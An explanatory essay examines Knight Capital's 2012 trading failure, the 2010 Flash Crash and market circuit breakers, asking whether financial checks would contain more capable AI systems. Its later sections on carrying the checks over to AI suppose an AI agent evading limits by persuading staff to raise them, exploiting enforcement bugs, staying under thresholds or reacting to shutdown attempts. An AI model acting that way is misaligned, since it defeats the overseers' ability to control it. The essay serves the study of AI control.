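# Do contained market failures show that the checks are robust or that the algorithms were simple?

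## Knight Capital's 45 minutes and two ways to read them

Trading algorithms are computer programs that choose, split up or send orders in financial markets, usually far faster than a person could. They have malfunctioned many times, and the damage has usually stopped at one firm or a short burst of odd prices. One explanation is that checks such as risk limits, trading halts, capital requirements and staff who can switch a system off contained the damage. Another is that the programs were too simple to strain those checks much, in which case their history is a poor guide to what more capable AI systems would do. The failure at Knight Capital Group on 1 August 2012 is a good case for comparing the two explanations because a regulator investigated it closely and nearly every kind of check had a chance to work.

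Knight was an American market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy shares from sellers and sell them to buyers. Market makers supply liquidity, the ease with which traders can buy or sell without moving the price much. In 2011 and 2012 Knight's trading, for itself and its customers, made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012 a fault in one of its programs sent millions of unintended orders into the market, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

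### Old code, a reused flag and a missed server

An order is an instruction to buy or sell some quantity of a security. Brokers often use an execution algorithm to split an order into pieces and choose where to send each one. Knight's algorithm, a router called SMARS, took in a "parent" order from elsewhere in Knight's systems and sent "child" orders to exchanges and other venues until it had filled the parent. The router had to keep count of the shares traded so that, for example, it stopped sending child orders once they had bought the 500 shares a customer wanted.

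SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which originally counted filled orders. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where other software could still call it. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg could send child orders but could not register that the market had filled them. This did no harm for seven years because nothing called the function.

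The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) planned to open a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes/no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July Knight copied the new code onto the eight SMARS servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody did. As a result, a "yes" flag ran the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

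When trading opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth rapidly sent child orders for each parent order and kept sending them regardless of how many shares it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the parent orders were filled, but nothing passed that information to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 small retail orders turned into over 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. On average, each customer order led to nearly 19,000 trades and about 1.9 million shares traded.

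Knight's staff made things worse. They looked for the cause while the system was still trading, and in one attempted fix they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. They presumably suspected that code because it had gone live that morning. Flagged orders arriving at those servers then set off Power Peg there too.

### How fast the position outgrew the firm

When the orders stopped, Knight was long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It owned the long shares and would gain if their prices rose. It had sold the short shares without owning them, so it would have to buy them back later and would lose if their prices rose. The two sides added up to a gross position of about $6.65 billion, which grew by an average of about $148 million a minute over the 45 minutes, or $2.5 million a second.

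Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012) reports that on 30 June the group's two main US brokerage subsidiaries, which merged that day, held a combined $292 million in net capital, the cushion of liquid assets that US rules require a broker to keep. The whole group had $365 million in cash and $1,497 million in shareholders' equity. At its average rate of growth, the position passed the net capital in about two minutes, the cash in two and a half, and the equity in ten, and it finished at more than four times the equity.

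Knight lost money largely because its own trades moved prices against it. The SEC found that in 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those, Knight accounted for more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%. A firm that buys at prices it has pushed up and then has to sell at ordinary ones loses the difference. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) reports that other firms' computers also joined in once trading surged. Knight first put the loss at $440 million, but its third-quarter results, released in October (Knight Capital Group, 2012), gave a final figure of $461.1 million before tax. That is about 7% of the gross position and 31% of the June equity.

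The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) put the losses at about $10 million a minute. At that rate Knight would have used up its entire equity by around noon. But $433 million of that equity was goodwill and other intangible assets, and a firm cannot pay anyone with goodwill, so a quarter past eleven is more realistic. These estimates are crude and probably too late, since larger positions cost more to unload and the fault had spread to more servers. Once the equity was gone, further losses would have started to fall on the firms that had lent to Knight or traded with it. Knight's staff stopped the router roughly one to two hours before the estimated time.

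### The checks inside Knight

The table lists the checks in the order in which each could have acted.

| Check | When it could have acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Second person reviewing the installation | 27–31 July | Absent |
| Automated emails about the error | From 8:01 on 1 August | Failed: 97 arrived, nobody acted |
| Pre-trade controls on the router's orders | From 9:30 | Absent, or did not apply |
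| Automatic firm-wide capital threshold | Within minutes of 9:30 | Absent |
| Staff watching positions | From 9:30 | Worked late, after one fix that backfired |
| NYSE staff slowing trading by hand | From 9:30 | Worked in part |
| Circuit breakers on single stocks | From 9:45 | Worked in a handful of stocks |
| Market-wide circuit breakers | During the trading day | Did not apply |
| Trade cancellation | Same day | Worked as written, in six stocks |
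| Sale of the positions | After 4:00 p.m. | Worked, at a heavy price |
| Knight's own capital | 1–6 August | Absorbed the loss but did not keep lenders' confidence |
| Private rescue capital | By the morning of 6 August | Worked |
| Merger with another firm | July 2013 | Ended Knight's independence |
| SEC penalty | October 2013 | Came after the event |

The most important entries are the ones for controls that did not exist, because the law already required them. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. Brokers had to comply with most of it by 14 July 2011 and with the rest by 30 November, so the whole rule had been in force for eight months when Knight failed. It applies to any broker with direct access to an exchange, whether trading for customers or for itself. Its main requirement is for pre-trade controls, which apply limits to an order before it reaches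 the market. These controls must block orders that would take a customer or the firm itself over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also block erroneous orders, meaning those that fall outside sensible limits on price or size or look like duplicates. The rule also requires a written description of the controls, regular reviews, and a yearly certification by the chief executive. Its stated aims include protecting "the stability of the financial system".

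Most of Knight's controls were upstream of SMARS, in the systems that received customers' orders, so they could not catch a fault inside the router. The SEC pointed out that Knight had nothing that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. Even a rough comparison would have shown 212 orders going in and millions coming out. One control did apply to the child orders, keeping their prices within 9.5% of the best market price at the time the parent order arrived. But it did not cover orders received before the opening for the opening auction, and all 212 parent orders were of this type.

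Knight also lacked an effective capital threshold. The unexplained shares collected in a holding account, the "33 Account", which had a gross limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. At the average pace, the position passed $2 million in under a second. Elsewhere in the firm, certain strategies of one trading group did have a simple kill switch, a means of cutting a trader or a system off from the market at once. They shut down automatically when their profit and loss went outside set limits. SMARS had no equivalent, and the technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

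Knight was a large, regulated firm, yet it still had these gaps a year after the deadline. Before July 2011 its compliance department had discussed the rule with the business and technology units and concluded that the firm satisfied it. They had largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what might go wrong inside SMARS. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certification that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is weaker than certifying that it did comply; the SEC accepted that this was a drafting error. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk went on using test data after a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, sent out automated quotes based on it on the Monday morning, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders too. The rule was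 also new and fairly general. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on it, which made the Knight order informative for other brokers.

From about 8:01 a.m., orders for pre-market trading triggered automated emails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Ninety-seven of them reached a group of Knight staff before the opening. The SEC treated them as a missed opportunity, while accepting that Knight had not designed them as alerts and that staff did not usually read them. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) objects to this style of explanation. It draws on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who argues that listing what people could have done, using facts that only became clear later, does not explain what they did. That seems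 right about blame, but it matters less for judging the check. An error message that works only if somebody happens to notice it among routine emails is a weak safeguard, even if it was reasonable to ignore it.

People eventually stopped the fault, but with poor tools. Senior staff noticed positions building up in the 33 Account at the opening. Their monitoring program, PMON, displayed positions after the trades had happened and could not block orders. It raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also lagged when volume was high. Because the account held leftover positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Fortune reported that Knight had disabled the faulty program by 10:15.

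### The checks outside Knight

While Knight's engineers searched, the exchange began to react. Jason Weisberg, a trader on the NYSE floor with Seaport Securities, told Financial Advisor in *Knight Market Making Unit Had Technical Issue in Early Swings* that officials spotted the odd prices and "put the brakes on", but missed some because so many appeared at once. At least six stocks also tripped circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices move by more than a set amount.

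US regulators had introduced these breakers after the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when many share prices plunged and recovered within an afternoon. *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers*, from the SEC's investor-education office, explains that the 2010 version paused a stock on every US market for at least five minutes if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. The SEC (2011) approved an expansion of the scheme in June 2011. The breakers stayed off until 9:45 to avoid disturbing the opening, so they did not cover the first 15 of Knight's 45 minutes. That would have been long enough at the average pace to build a position of $2.2 billion. There were also few halts compared with the 37 stocks that moved more than 10% while Knight did most of the trading. A price can move 10% over 45 minutes without moving that much in any five. Shares in Molycorp, a mining company, moved between $14.35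 and $17.50 in that period on more than twice their usual full-day volume, the Daily Maverick reported.

The older market-wide breakers, which stop all trading when the Dow Jones Industrial Average falls by 10%, 20% or 30%, never came close to triggering. HPPR's *Sharp Swings in Stocks Renew Concerns About Computer Trading* (2012) reported that the Dow was up about 0.25% shortly before 1 p.m. Knight's purchases and sales were almost equal in size, so they put little net pressure on the market as a whole, whatever their effect on individual stocks.

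The NYSE then had to decide which trades would stand. After the Flash Crash, the exchanges had cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from the level just before the plunge. They chose that cut-off afterwards, and traders found it arbitrary. The rule changes in the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2010) set the thresholds in advance and removed much of the exchanges' discretion. In August 2012 the NYSE reviewed irregular trading in 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. One was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the day before and reached $14.76. The NYSE cancelled trades in that stock at or above $4.68, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading on New York Stock Exchange*.

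Knight wanted the exchanges to cancel many more trades, but the SEC held to the rules, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that the campaign group Better Markets relayed in *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial Crash* (2012). This check did its job of giving everyone else certainty. Firms that had sold to Knight at inflated prices kept the money, so the rule helped confine the loss to Knight but also brought it closer to collapse. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, later told Traders Magazine that there was nothing "concrete planned" to change the rule, as Financial Planning's *Schapiro: No "Concrete Plan" to Alter Erroneous Trade Rules* reported.

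Knight still held billions of dollars of unwanted shares. Selling them on the open market would have moved prices a second time, so its executives waited for the close and looked for a single buyer. Goldman Sachs bought the positions in one block that evening. *All Eyes on Knight Capital Group Inc* (The Markets Are Open, 2012) attributes this account to anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC, and puts the cost to Knight at $440 million.

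Knight's equity was three times the loss, but the company nearly failed because a trading firm depends on short-term funding that lenders can withdraw within days. Its shares fell 32% on the Wednesday and another 63% on the Thursday. In its 10-Q, Knight reported "substantial doubt" about its ability to continue in business, but said its brokerage subsidiaries had met their net capital requirements at all times. The SEC's order lists "significant net capital problems" among the consequences. These accounts of net capital are hard to reconcile, because the loss was larger than the brokers' combined net capital in June. Perhaps the parent company moved money into the broker in time.

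Before the market opened on Monday 6 August, Jefferies, Blackstone, GETCO, Stephens, Stifel and TD Ameritrade bought $400 million of Knight's preferred shares, which could be converted into ordinary shares at $1.50 each (Knight Capital Group, 2012). Once converted, the new shares would make up about 73% of the company. A deal of that size normally needs a shareholder vote, but Knight used an exception in the NYSE's rules for firms in danger. The exchange also agreed to file a rule change to shorten the waiting period, because the investors would not go ahead otherwise. Knight told shareholders that the daily funding it needed for routine business might have stopped. GETCO combined with Knight in July 2013. That October, Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

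Some of these outside checks are rules that apply no matter which firm is in trouble. No rule required anyone to take part in the block sale or the rescue. Those worked because particular firms judged, over an evening and a weekend, that the shares Knight held, and then Knight itself, were worth buying at the price.

### What makes a failure contained

A contained failure is a malfunction whose losses are limited to one firm or a brief price disturbance, without a public rescue or lasting harm to the financial system. Whether a case qualifies depends on how large the loss was relative to the capital available to absorb it, how long the disturbance lasted, how many firms it endangered, and whether ending it took public money.

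Knight passes all four tests, some by a wider margin than others. The loss was about 31% of the group's equity. Prices were disturbed for 45 minutes, though the funding crisis ran until the following Monday. Many other traders got better or worse prices than they should have, and Knight's clients had to send their orders elsewhere for a time, but only Knight was in danger of failing. The government provided no money.

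The definition concerns the outcome and leaves the cause open. It is also fairly undemanding, since the failure would count as contained even if Knight had gone bankrupt, as long as it paid everyone it owed. It also doesn't measure how close a failure came to not being contained. The experts in the Journal's report thought that regulators had more reason to worry about Knight's loss of capital than about the Flash Crash, even though the Flash Crash was the more violent market event. Prices recovered by themselves in 2010, but Knight, a market maker that handled a tenth of US share trading, might not have recovered on its own.

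### The two readings

The robust-checks reading is that failures stay contained because the checks work, and that the checks would work on more capable systems too. Schapiro gave an early version of the first half within days. *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012), by the law firm CMS, quotes her statement, which called the event unacceptable but said that measures introduced after the Flash Crash "helped to limit its impact", naming the circuit breakers and the clear cancellation rules. On this reading, the inner layer of checks failed at Knight and the outer layers held. Shareholders took the loss, as they should, and private firms bought what was left. The inner layer failed simply because Knight had not installed the controls the law required. A capital threshold that worked would have cut off the router within minutes, without anyone needing to know what Power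 Peg was. This is the strongest part of the argument as it applies to AI, because a hard limit on orders does not depend on understanding the program that sends them, and so should hold against a clever program as well as a broken one.

On the simple-algorithms reading, failures stayed contained because the algorithms were too limited to test the checks hard. Power Peg repeated one step. It had no goal that a trading halt could block, and it did nothing to stay under a limit or to keep running once staff had found it. It piled its trades into one account, where senior people noticed them at the opening, and error messages naming it had been going out for an hour and a half before that. Few faults would be easier to catch, yet it ran for 45 minutes and came close to destroying the firm. On this reading, the staff's late success in stopping Power Peg doesn't show that the checks are robust,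 because the program could not respond to what they did. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a sequence of actions, might be able to.

Both readings have to allow for luck. Power Peg happened to buy about as much as it sold, the market was quiet that day, and Goldman Sachs wanted the business. If nearly all of the $6.65 billion had been on one side, on an afternoon like 6 May 2010, the same fault would have tested the outer checks much harder, even with an algorithm that was no more sophisticated.

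The two readings differ most over the check that Knight lacked. Supporters of the first can say that an automatic capital threshold would have ended the episode in its opening minutes, and on the SEC's facts that is very hard to dispute. But Knight's program exceeded a $2 million limit in its first second. A threshold would not stop a system that stays just below it, or many systems at different firms that each stay below their own thresholds while all selling the same shares.

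## The case that the checks are robust

A maximum order size of less than a million shares rejects a million-share order whether it comes from a typing mistake, forgotten code like Knight Capital's or a program built to push prices around. Most financial checks similarly measure a price, a quantity, a position or an amount of capital, and act when the number passes a limit. A trader who hides bad intentions well might get past a check that had to detect them, but hiding them doesn't help against a check that only has to count shares correctly.

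A $50 million position limit still works if a clever trader responds by holding $49 million, because the limit is meant to cap the size of the position. Many traders selling at once, each within its own limit, are a harder problem, but some checks respond to their combined effect. For example, a rule that halts the whole market when an index falls by 7% applies no matter how many accounts or firms are selling.

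No single check has to be perfect, because an order passes through several, run by different organisations, and a fault in one should leave the others in place. After a failure, regulators and exchanges repair what broke. US markets provide a fair amount of evidence on both points.

### From a single order to the whole market

The layers are easiest to see in futures, which are agreements to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Futures on a share index let investors bet on the whole market or protect against a fall in it. According to Futures Fundamentals' *Market Protections of an Electronic Trade*, the exchange rejects an order that is over the maximum quantity. The order must also fit within a credit limit set by the trader's clearing firm, which guarantees the trader's obligations. Price banding then rejects bids and offers far from the current market price. An order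 joins the order book, the list of orders waiting to be traded, only if it passes all three checks.

Other checks monitor prices directly. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes two used on its futures exchanges, the largest in the United States. Velocity logic is triggered when the gap between the highest and lowest prices within a very short window is too wide. Dynamic circuit breakers cap the move over a longer period, usually an hour, at a percentage of the previous settlement price. The longer window matters because a price can move far in small steps, as some did on the morning of Knight's failure without triggering a five-minute breaker.

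In April 2013, US exchanges began replacing the 2010 circuit breakers for single shares with a system called limit up-limit down. It sets a moving band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either side for most large companies' shares, 10% for most others, and wider for very low-priced shares. Trades cannot happen outside the band. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes. The bands are meant to prevent trades at bad prices, whereas the 2010 breakers stopped trading after a bad price had appeared.

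Trading halts also cover the whole market. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes halts that begin when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, falls a set percentage below its previous close. A fall of 7% stops all trading in US shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% does so again. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that a 20% fall also closes US share-index futures and options until the next trading day, so traders cannot move their selling there.

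Two further checks act after a trade. Exchanges can cancel clearly erroneous trades, under numerical thresholds that vary with the stock's price and the number of stocks affected. In 2012 the threshold for an event as wide as Knight's was 30% from a reference price, which is why few of that morning's trades qualified. In futures markets, a clearing house becomes the buyer to each seller and the seller to each buyer. It collects margin, a deposit against losses. International standards call for a deposit large enough to cover the loss on a position, over the time needed to close it out, in at least 99 cases out of 100. The clearing house also collects each day's actual losses in cash. If a member cannot pay, the clearing house closes the member's positions and uses the member's deposit, then the member's contribution to a shared default fund, then some of the clearing house's own capital and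 the other members' contributions.

Margin may be the hardest of these checks to get around by being clever, because a larger position takes more cash to hold. Even a trading program that predicted prices far better than its rivals would still need that cash.

### March 2020

The 7% halt had its first real test in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. On Monday 9 March the S&P 500 crossed the threshold at 9:34 a.m., four minutes after the opening, and on 12 March it did so at 9:35. On 16 March it crossed one second after the opening, and the halt began before most of the index's shares had completed their opening auctions. The fourth halt came at 12:56 p.m. on 18 March. The index finished those four days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12% and 5.2%, and never reached the 13% threshold.

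The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the mechanism had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its members were the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, with advisers from large trading and investment firms such as BlackRock, Citadel Securities and Jane Street. They knew the system well, but several were also assessing their own work. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' global trade body, reached a similar view in *Circuit breakers and market quality*, which found that, on average, returns stabilised after trading resumed, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Global Trading reported that the federation's researchers also found traders holding back from aggressive trading just before halts, contrary to the common worry that traders rush to sell before a halt and so push the price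 towards it.

This is decent evidence that the halts work mechanically, since every exchange stopped and restarted together four times in ten days under enormous pressure. It is weaker evidence that the halts calmed the market, because selling often eases after a violent fall anyway and nobody could observe the same mornings without a halt. The Federal Reserve also cut interest rates to nearly zero on 15 March and announced support for short-term lending two days later. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. That doesn't count against the halts, which are meant to give people time to think and place orders, but it means we can't tell from closing prices whether they helped. There is also evidence from elsewhere that a badly designed halt can do harm.

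News caused the market's fall in March 2020. The best example of a trading halt dealing with a disturbance that came largely from automated trading is the 2010 flash crash.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash, US share prices lost about $1 trillion in value in less than half an hour and recovered most of it almost as fast. The main official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), written jointly by staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Its account begins with an ordinary investor selling too quickly, though later investigators also blamed deceptive orders from a London trader, Navinder Sarao.

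At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already volatile and liquidity was thinning, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, and this many were worth about $4.1 billion. The company wanted to protect shares it already owned against a fall. It used an execution algorithm set to sell at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. Volume is normally a reasonable guide to how much a market can absorb. In a panic it is a bad one, because frightened traders passing contracts back and forth also produce volume. The more they traded, the faster the algorithm sold. (How blindly it sold is disputed. Later research found that about half its orders had a price limit.)

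High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts, along with other intermediaries and some longer-term buyers. Other traders bought the cheap futures and immediately sold shares or funds that track the same index, which spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, used records of every E-mini transaction over four days and found that the fast traders and traditional market makers together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, less than a twelfth of the size of the sale.

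By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, at roughly 2,700 a minute. At 2:45:28 the orders waiting to buy totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the depth at the start of the day. They could absorb about 23 seconds of the algorithm's selling at its average pace.

At that moment the exchange's automatic safeguard, Stop Logic, paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Stop Logic is designed to interrupt cascades of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. Each one that executes can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. Stop Logic paused trading if a run of these orders would move the E-mini more than six index points, or roughly half a percent. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no orders could execute. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction, as it does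 at the start of each trading day.

Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise. That sequence doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but there is good reason to believe it helped. The market was short of waiting buyers, and a pause lets buy orders build up before any are filled. The staff also found that the algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so the recovery did not depend on the algorithm stopping.

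The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the episode in the first chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the risks of machines that surpass human abilities. He observed that automation helped cause the crash but also helped end it, because the pause was automatic, set up by people who had foreseen that events might move too fast for humans to respond. This supports the view that the checks are robust, since nobody at the exchange needed to know who was selling or why, and no one could have worked it out in the time available. But Bostrom drew a more demanding lesson, that safety functions for fast systems need to be in place beforehand. The pause met that requirement, but it does not show that designers will usually foresee the right event.

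Many individual shares were hit harder than the E-mini. Their buyers disappeared while the E-mini recovered, and some shares traded for a penny. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40. The exchanges eventually cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the plunge, and most securities were trading at sensible prices again.

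All E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, so a pause there stopped all of it. American shares trade on many venues at once. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading on its own floor, but orders could go elsewhere. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, judge that those slowdowns did nothing to relieve the distress. The breakers that regulators introduced that summer closed this gap by applying to every US market at once, so in this case the claim that checks improve after failures looks right.

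### Carrying the checks over to AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed argument that this approach will work for AI in general. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute (unrelated to Knight Capital), treats AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity. They think debates about controlling AI focus too much on two extremes: giving the system good values and trusting it, or having a person approve every action. With the second, the person tends to approve actions without scrutiny, or else the product becomes too slow to compete with a less safe one.

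Engineers have for decades used methods that fall between those extremes. A fail-safe puts a system into a predefined safe state when it malfunctions. A circuit breaker stops it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. Under the principle of least privilege, from computer security, each user or program gets access only to what its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend redundancy in critical parts and making actions reversible where possible. Finance already has versions of nearly all of these. Canceling trades, for example, reverses actions. A least-privilege rule for an AI trading agent might restrict it to one account, a short list of products and a maximum position, and prevent it from changing its own limits.

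Their reason for expecting this to work is similar to the argument from prices and positions. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they think the danger comes from power, meaning the ability to change the world, and people can decide how much power to give a capable system. A trading agent with a brilliant strategy and a $10 million limit has the power of a $10 million trader. This seems to be the best general reason to think that a check designed for simple programs could contain a much more capable one.

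The argument is conditional, as Narayanan and Kapoor openly state. They expect that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI assistance, and they say that control is much more tractable if this is correct. If they are wrong, a system might obtain power that nobody gave it, for example by persuading an employee to raise its order limit or by finding a fault in the software that enforces it. The limit would still not depend on the trader's motives, but it would depend on the trader being unable to change or bypass it, and Power Peg had no way to do either.

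They also discuss how ordinary incentives would fail if a company were so large that its accident could bring down much else. They propose resilience and decentralisation, so that no single failure is fatal. This would only partly protect financial markets. The stock market was highly decentralised in May 2010, with thousands of traders on many venues, and the crash came from how they reacted to each other.

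### Reliable firms in an accident-prone market

Two long-standing theories about dangerous technology disagree over whether good management can prevent serious accidents. Researchers of high-reliability organisations studied places such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do risky work for years with few disasters, and attributed this record to staff habits. Staff look for small failures and report them, resist simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises and let whoever knows most lead in an emergency, regardless of rank. On this theory, the lack of controls at Knight was a management failure that a better-run firm would have avoided.

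The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. He developed his theory of normal accidents from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems have parts that interact in ways nobody can foresee, and are so tightly coupled that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. He called accidents in such systems normal because he thought they would happen eventually, whatever the staff did. Adding safety devices may not help much, because each one complicates the system and can make people overconfident.

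Min and Borch tested both ideas on algorithmic trading. Their project included 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020. They also spent time inside Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that since 2014 has traded only with machine learning, in which a system develops its strategies from data. Their evidence supports the optimists about individual firms, up to a point. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both undersea cables that Tyler Capital used to monitor its system in Illinois. The system was still trading normally, but the firm decided that its slower backup wasn't good enough for monitoring and used its kill switch. The next year it paid a law firm to help it simulate a catastrophe, and had to loosen its controls to make the catastrophe possible.

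This case was clearly different from Knight's, but Tyler Capital still took almost 30 minutes to throw the switch. At Knight's average pace, a faulty program could have built a position of more than $4 billion in that time. The comparison is a little unfair because nothing was going wrong with Tyler's trades, and the firm would presumably have responded faster in a real emergency. Min and Borch think Tyler went further than most firms, but they still conclude that good habits probably need automatic safeguards to back them up. Tyler also volunteered to be named, so it is likely to be among the best examples available.

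Precautions that are sensible for one firm can do harm when many firms take them at once. On the afternoon of the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange's public price feed fell behind, by more than 20 seconds on average for some shares. Trading firms compare this feed with the faster private ones they buy from exchanges, and a mismatch suggests that one of them is wrong. A regulator would want a firm to stop trading on data it can't trust. Many firms did so automatically within a short time, which removed buyers from a falling market. Others stopped because they had hit their own loss limits. The SEC and CFTC staff did not think the data problem played a dominant role, though later researchers have argued that it was critical.

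Stop-loss orders can have the same effect without faulty data. Each order limits one firm's loss, but its sale lowers the price and can trigger the next firm's order. Because the orders stay hidden until the price reaches them, nobody can see the chain of sales in advance.

This weakens the argument from layers. If five checks each failed one time in ten, and the failures were independent, all five would fail together only once in 100,000. That calculation is invalid when a single event can disable several checks, or when one check causes problems for another. Responding to prices regardless of motive is an advantage of these checks, but it also means that the same price will trigger them at a hundred firms at once. The more firms adopt sensible limits, and the more alike those limits are, the more firms will leave the market together.

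Min and Borch overstate the damage when they write that fail-safes and halts did not stop local failures from "bringing down the entire financial system". Most prices had recovered within about 40 minutes of the start of the sale, so the failure was contained, and the five-second pause was one of those fail-safes. Their evidence does show that a single firm's withdrawal has different effects from a market-wide pause. A withdrawal leaves everyone else with one fewer firm to trade with, while a pause gives buyers time to return and means nobody has to trade against an empty order book. Checks on a single firm protect that firm but may hurt the market, so they need market-wide checks as a backup.

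One remedy would be to require some firms to stay in the market. Market makers' agreements with exchanges often require little of them. Min and Borch found that the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement for derivatives requires a market maker to be present for only half of a normal trading day. CME's Amsterdam exchange had the same minimum and excused firms altogether in extreme volatility, when the market needs them most. But a stricter duty could keep a firm trading when its system is malfunctioning and it ought to leave at once. Firms could also be made to trade with less borrowed money. Neither change would guarantee stability, but both address how firms affect one another, which good habits inside a firm cannot do.

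### How fast the checks improve

Regulators have repaired checks after most of the well-known failures, though the repairs have sometimes needed repairing too. The first market-wide halts were introduced after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6% in a day. Their thresholds were fixed numbers of points, which represented smaller percentage falls as share prices rose over the next decade. In October 1997 they closed the market after a fall of about 7%. Many people thought this unnecessary, and the exchanges moved to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. Those were too wide to halt trading during the Flash Crash. *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020), published by the US stock exchange IEX, reports a consensus afterwards that a halt would have been better. The exchanges then narrowed the thresholds and switched from the Dow to the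 broader S&P 500.

For AI, the speed of these repairs matters as well as their quality. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, double about every 3.6 months. The last column of the table applies that rate to each delay to show how much the time horizon would grow during a similar reform today, if the trend held.

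| Failure | Reform | Date of reform | Delay | Growth in AI time horizon over that delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of 19 October 1987 | First market-wide halts | 1988 | About a year | 10 times |
| Flash Crash, 6 May 2010 | Trial breakers on single shares | June 2010 | 5 weeks | 1.25 times |
| Flash Crash | Fixed thresholds for cancelling trades | September 2010 | 4 months | 2.2 times |
| Flash Crash | Price bands on single shares; market-wide halts at 7%, 13% and 20% | Approval in May 2012 | 25 months | 120 times |
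| Flash Crash | The same bands and halts | Start in April 2013 | 35 months | 850 times |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Regulation SCI, on the technology of exchanges and other market infrastructure | November 2014 | Nearly 28 months | 200 times |
| Halts of March 2020 | Closer alignment of futures limits with share halts | October 2020 | 7 months | 4 times |

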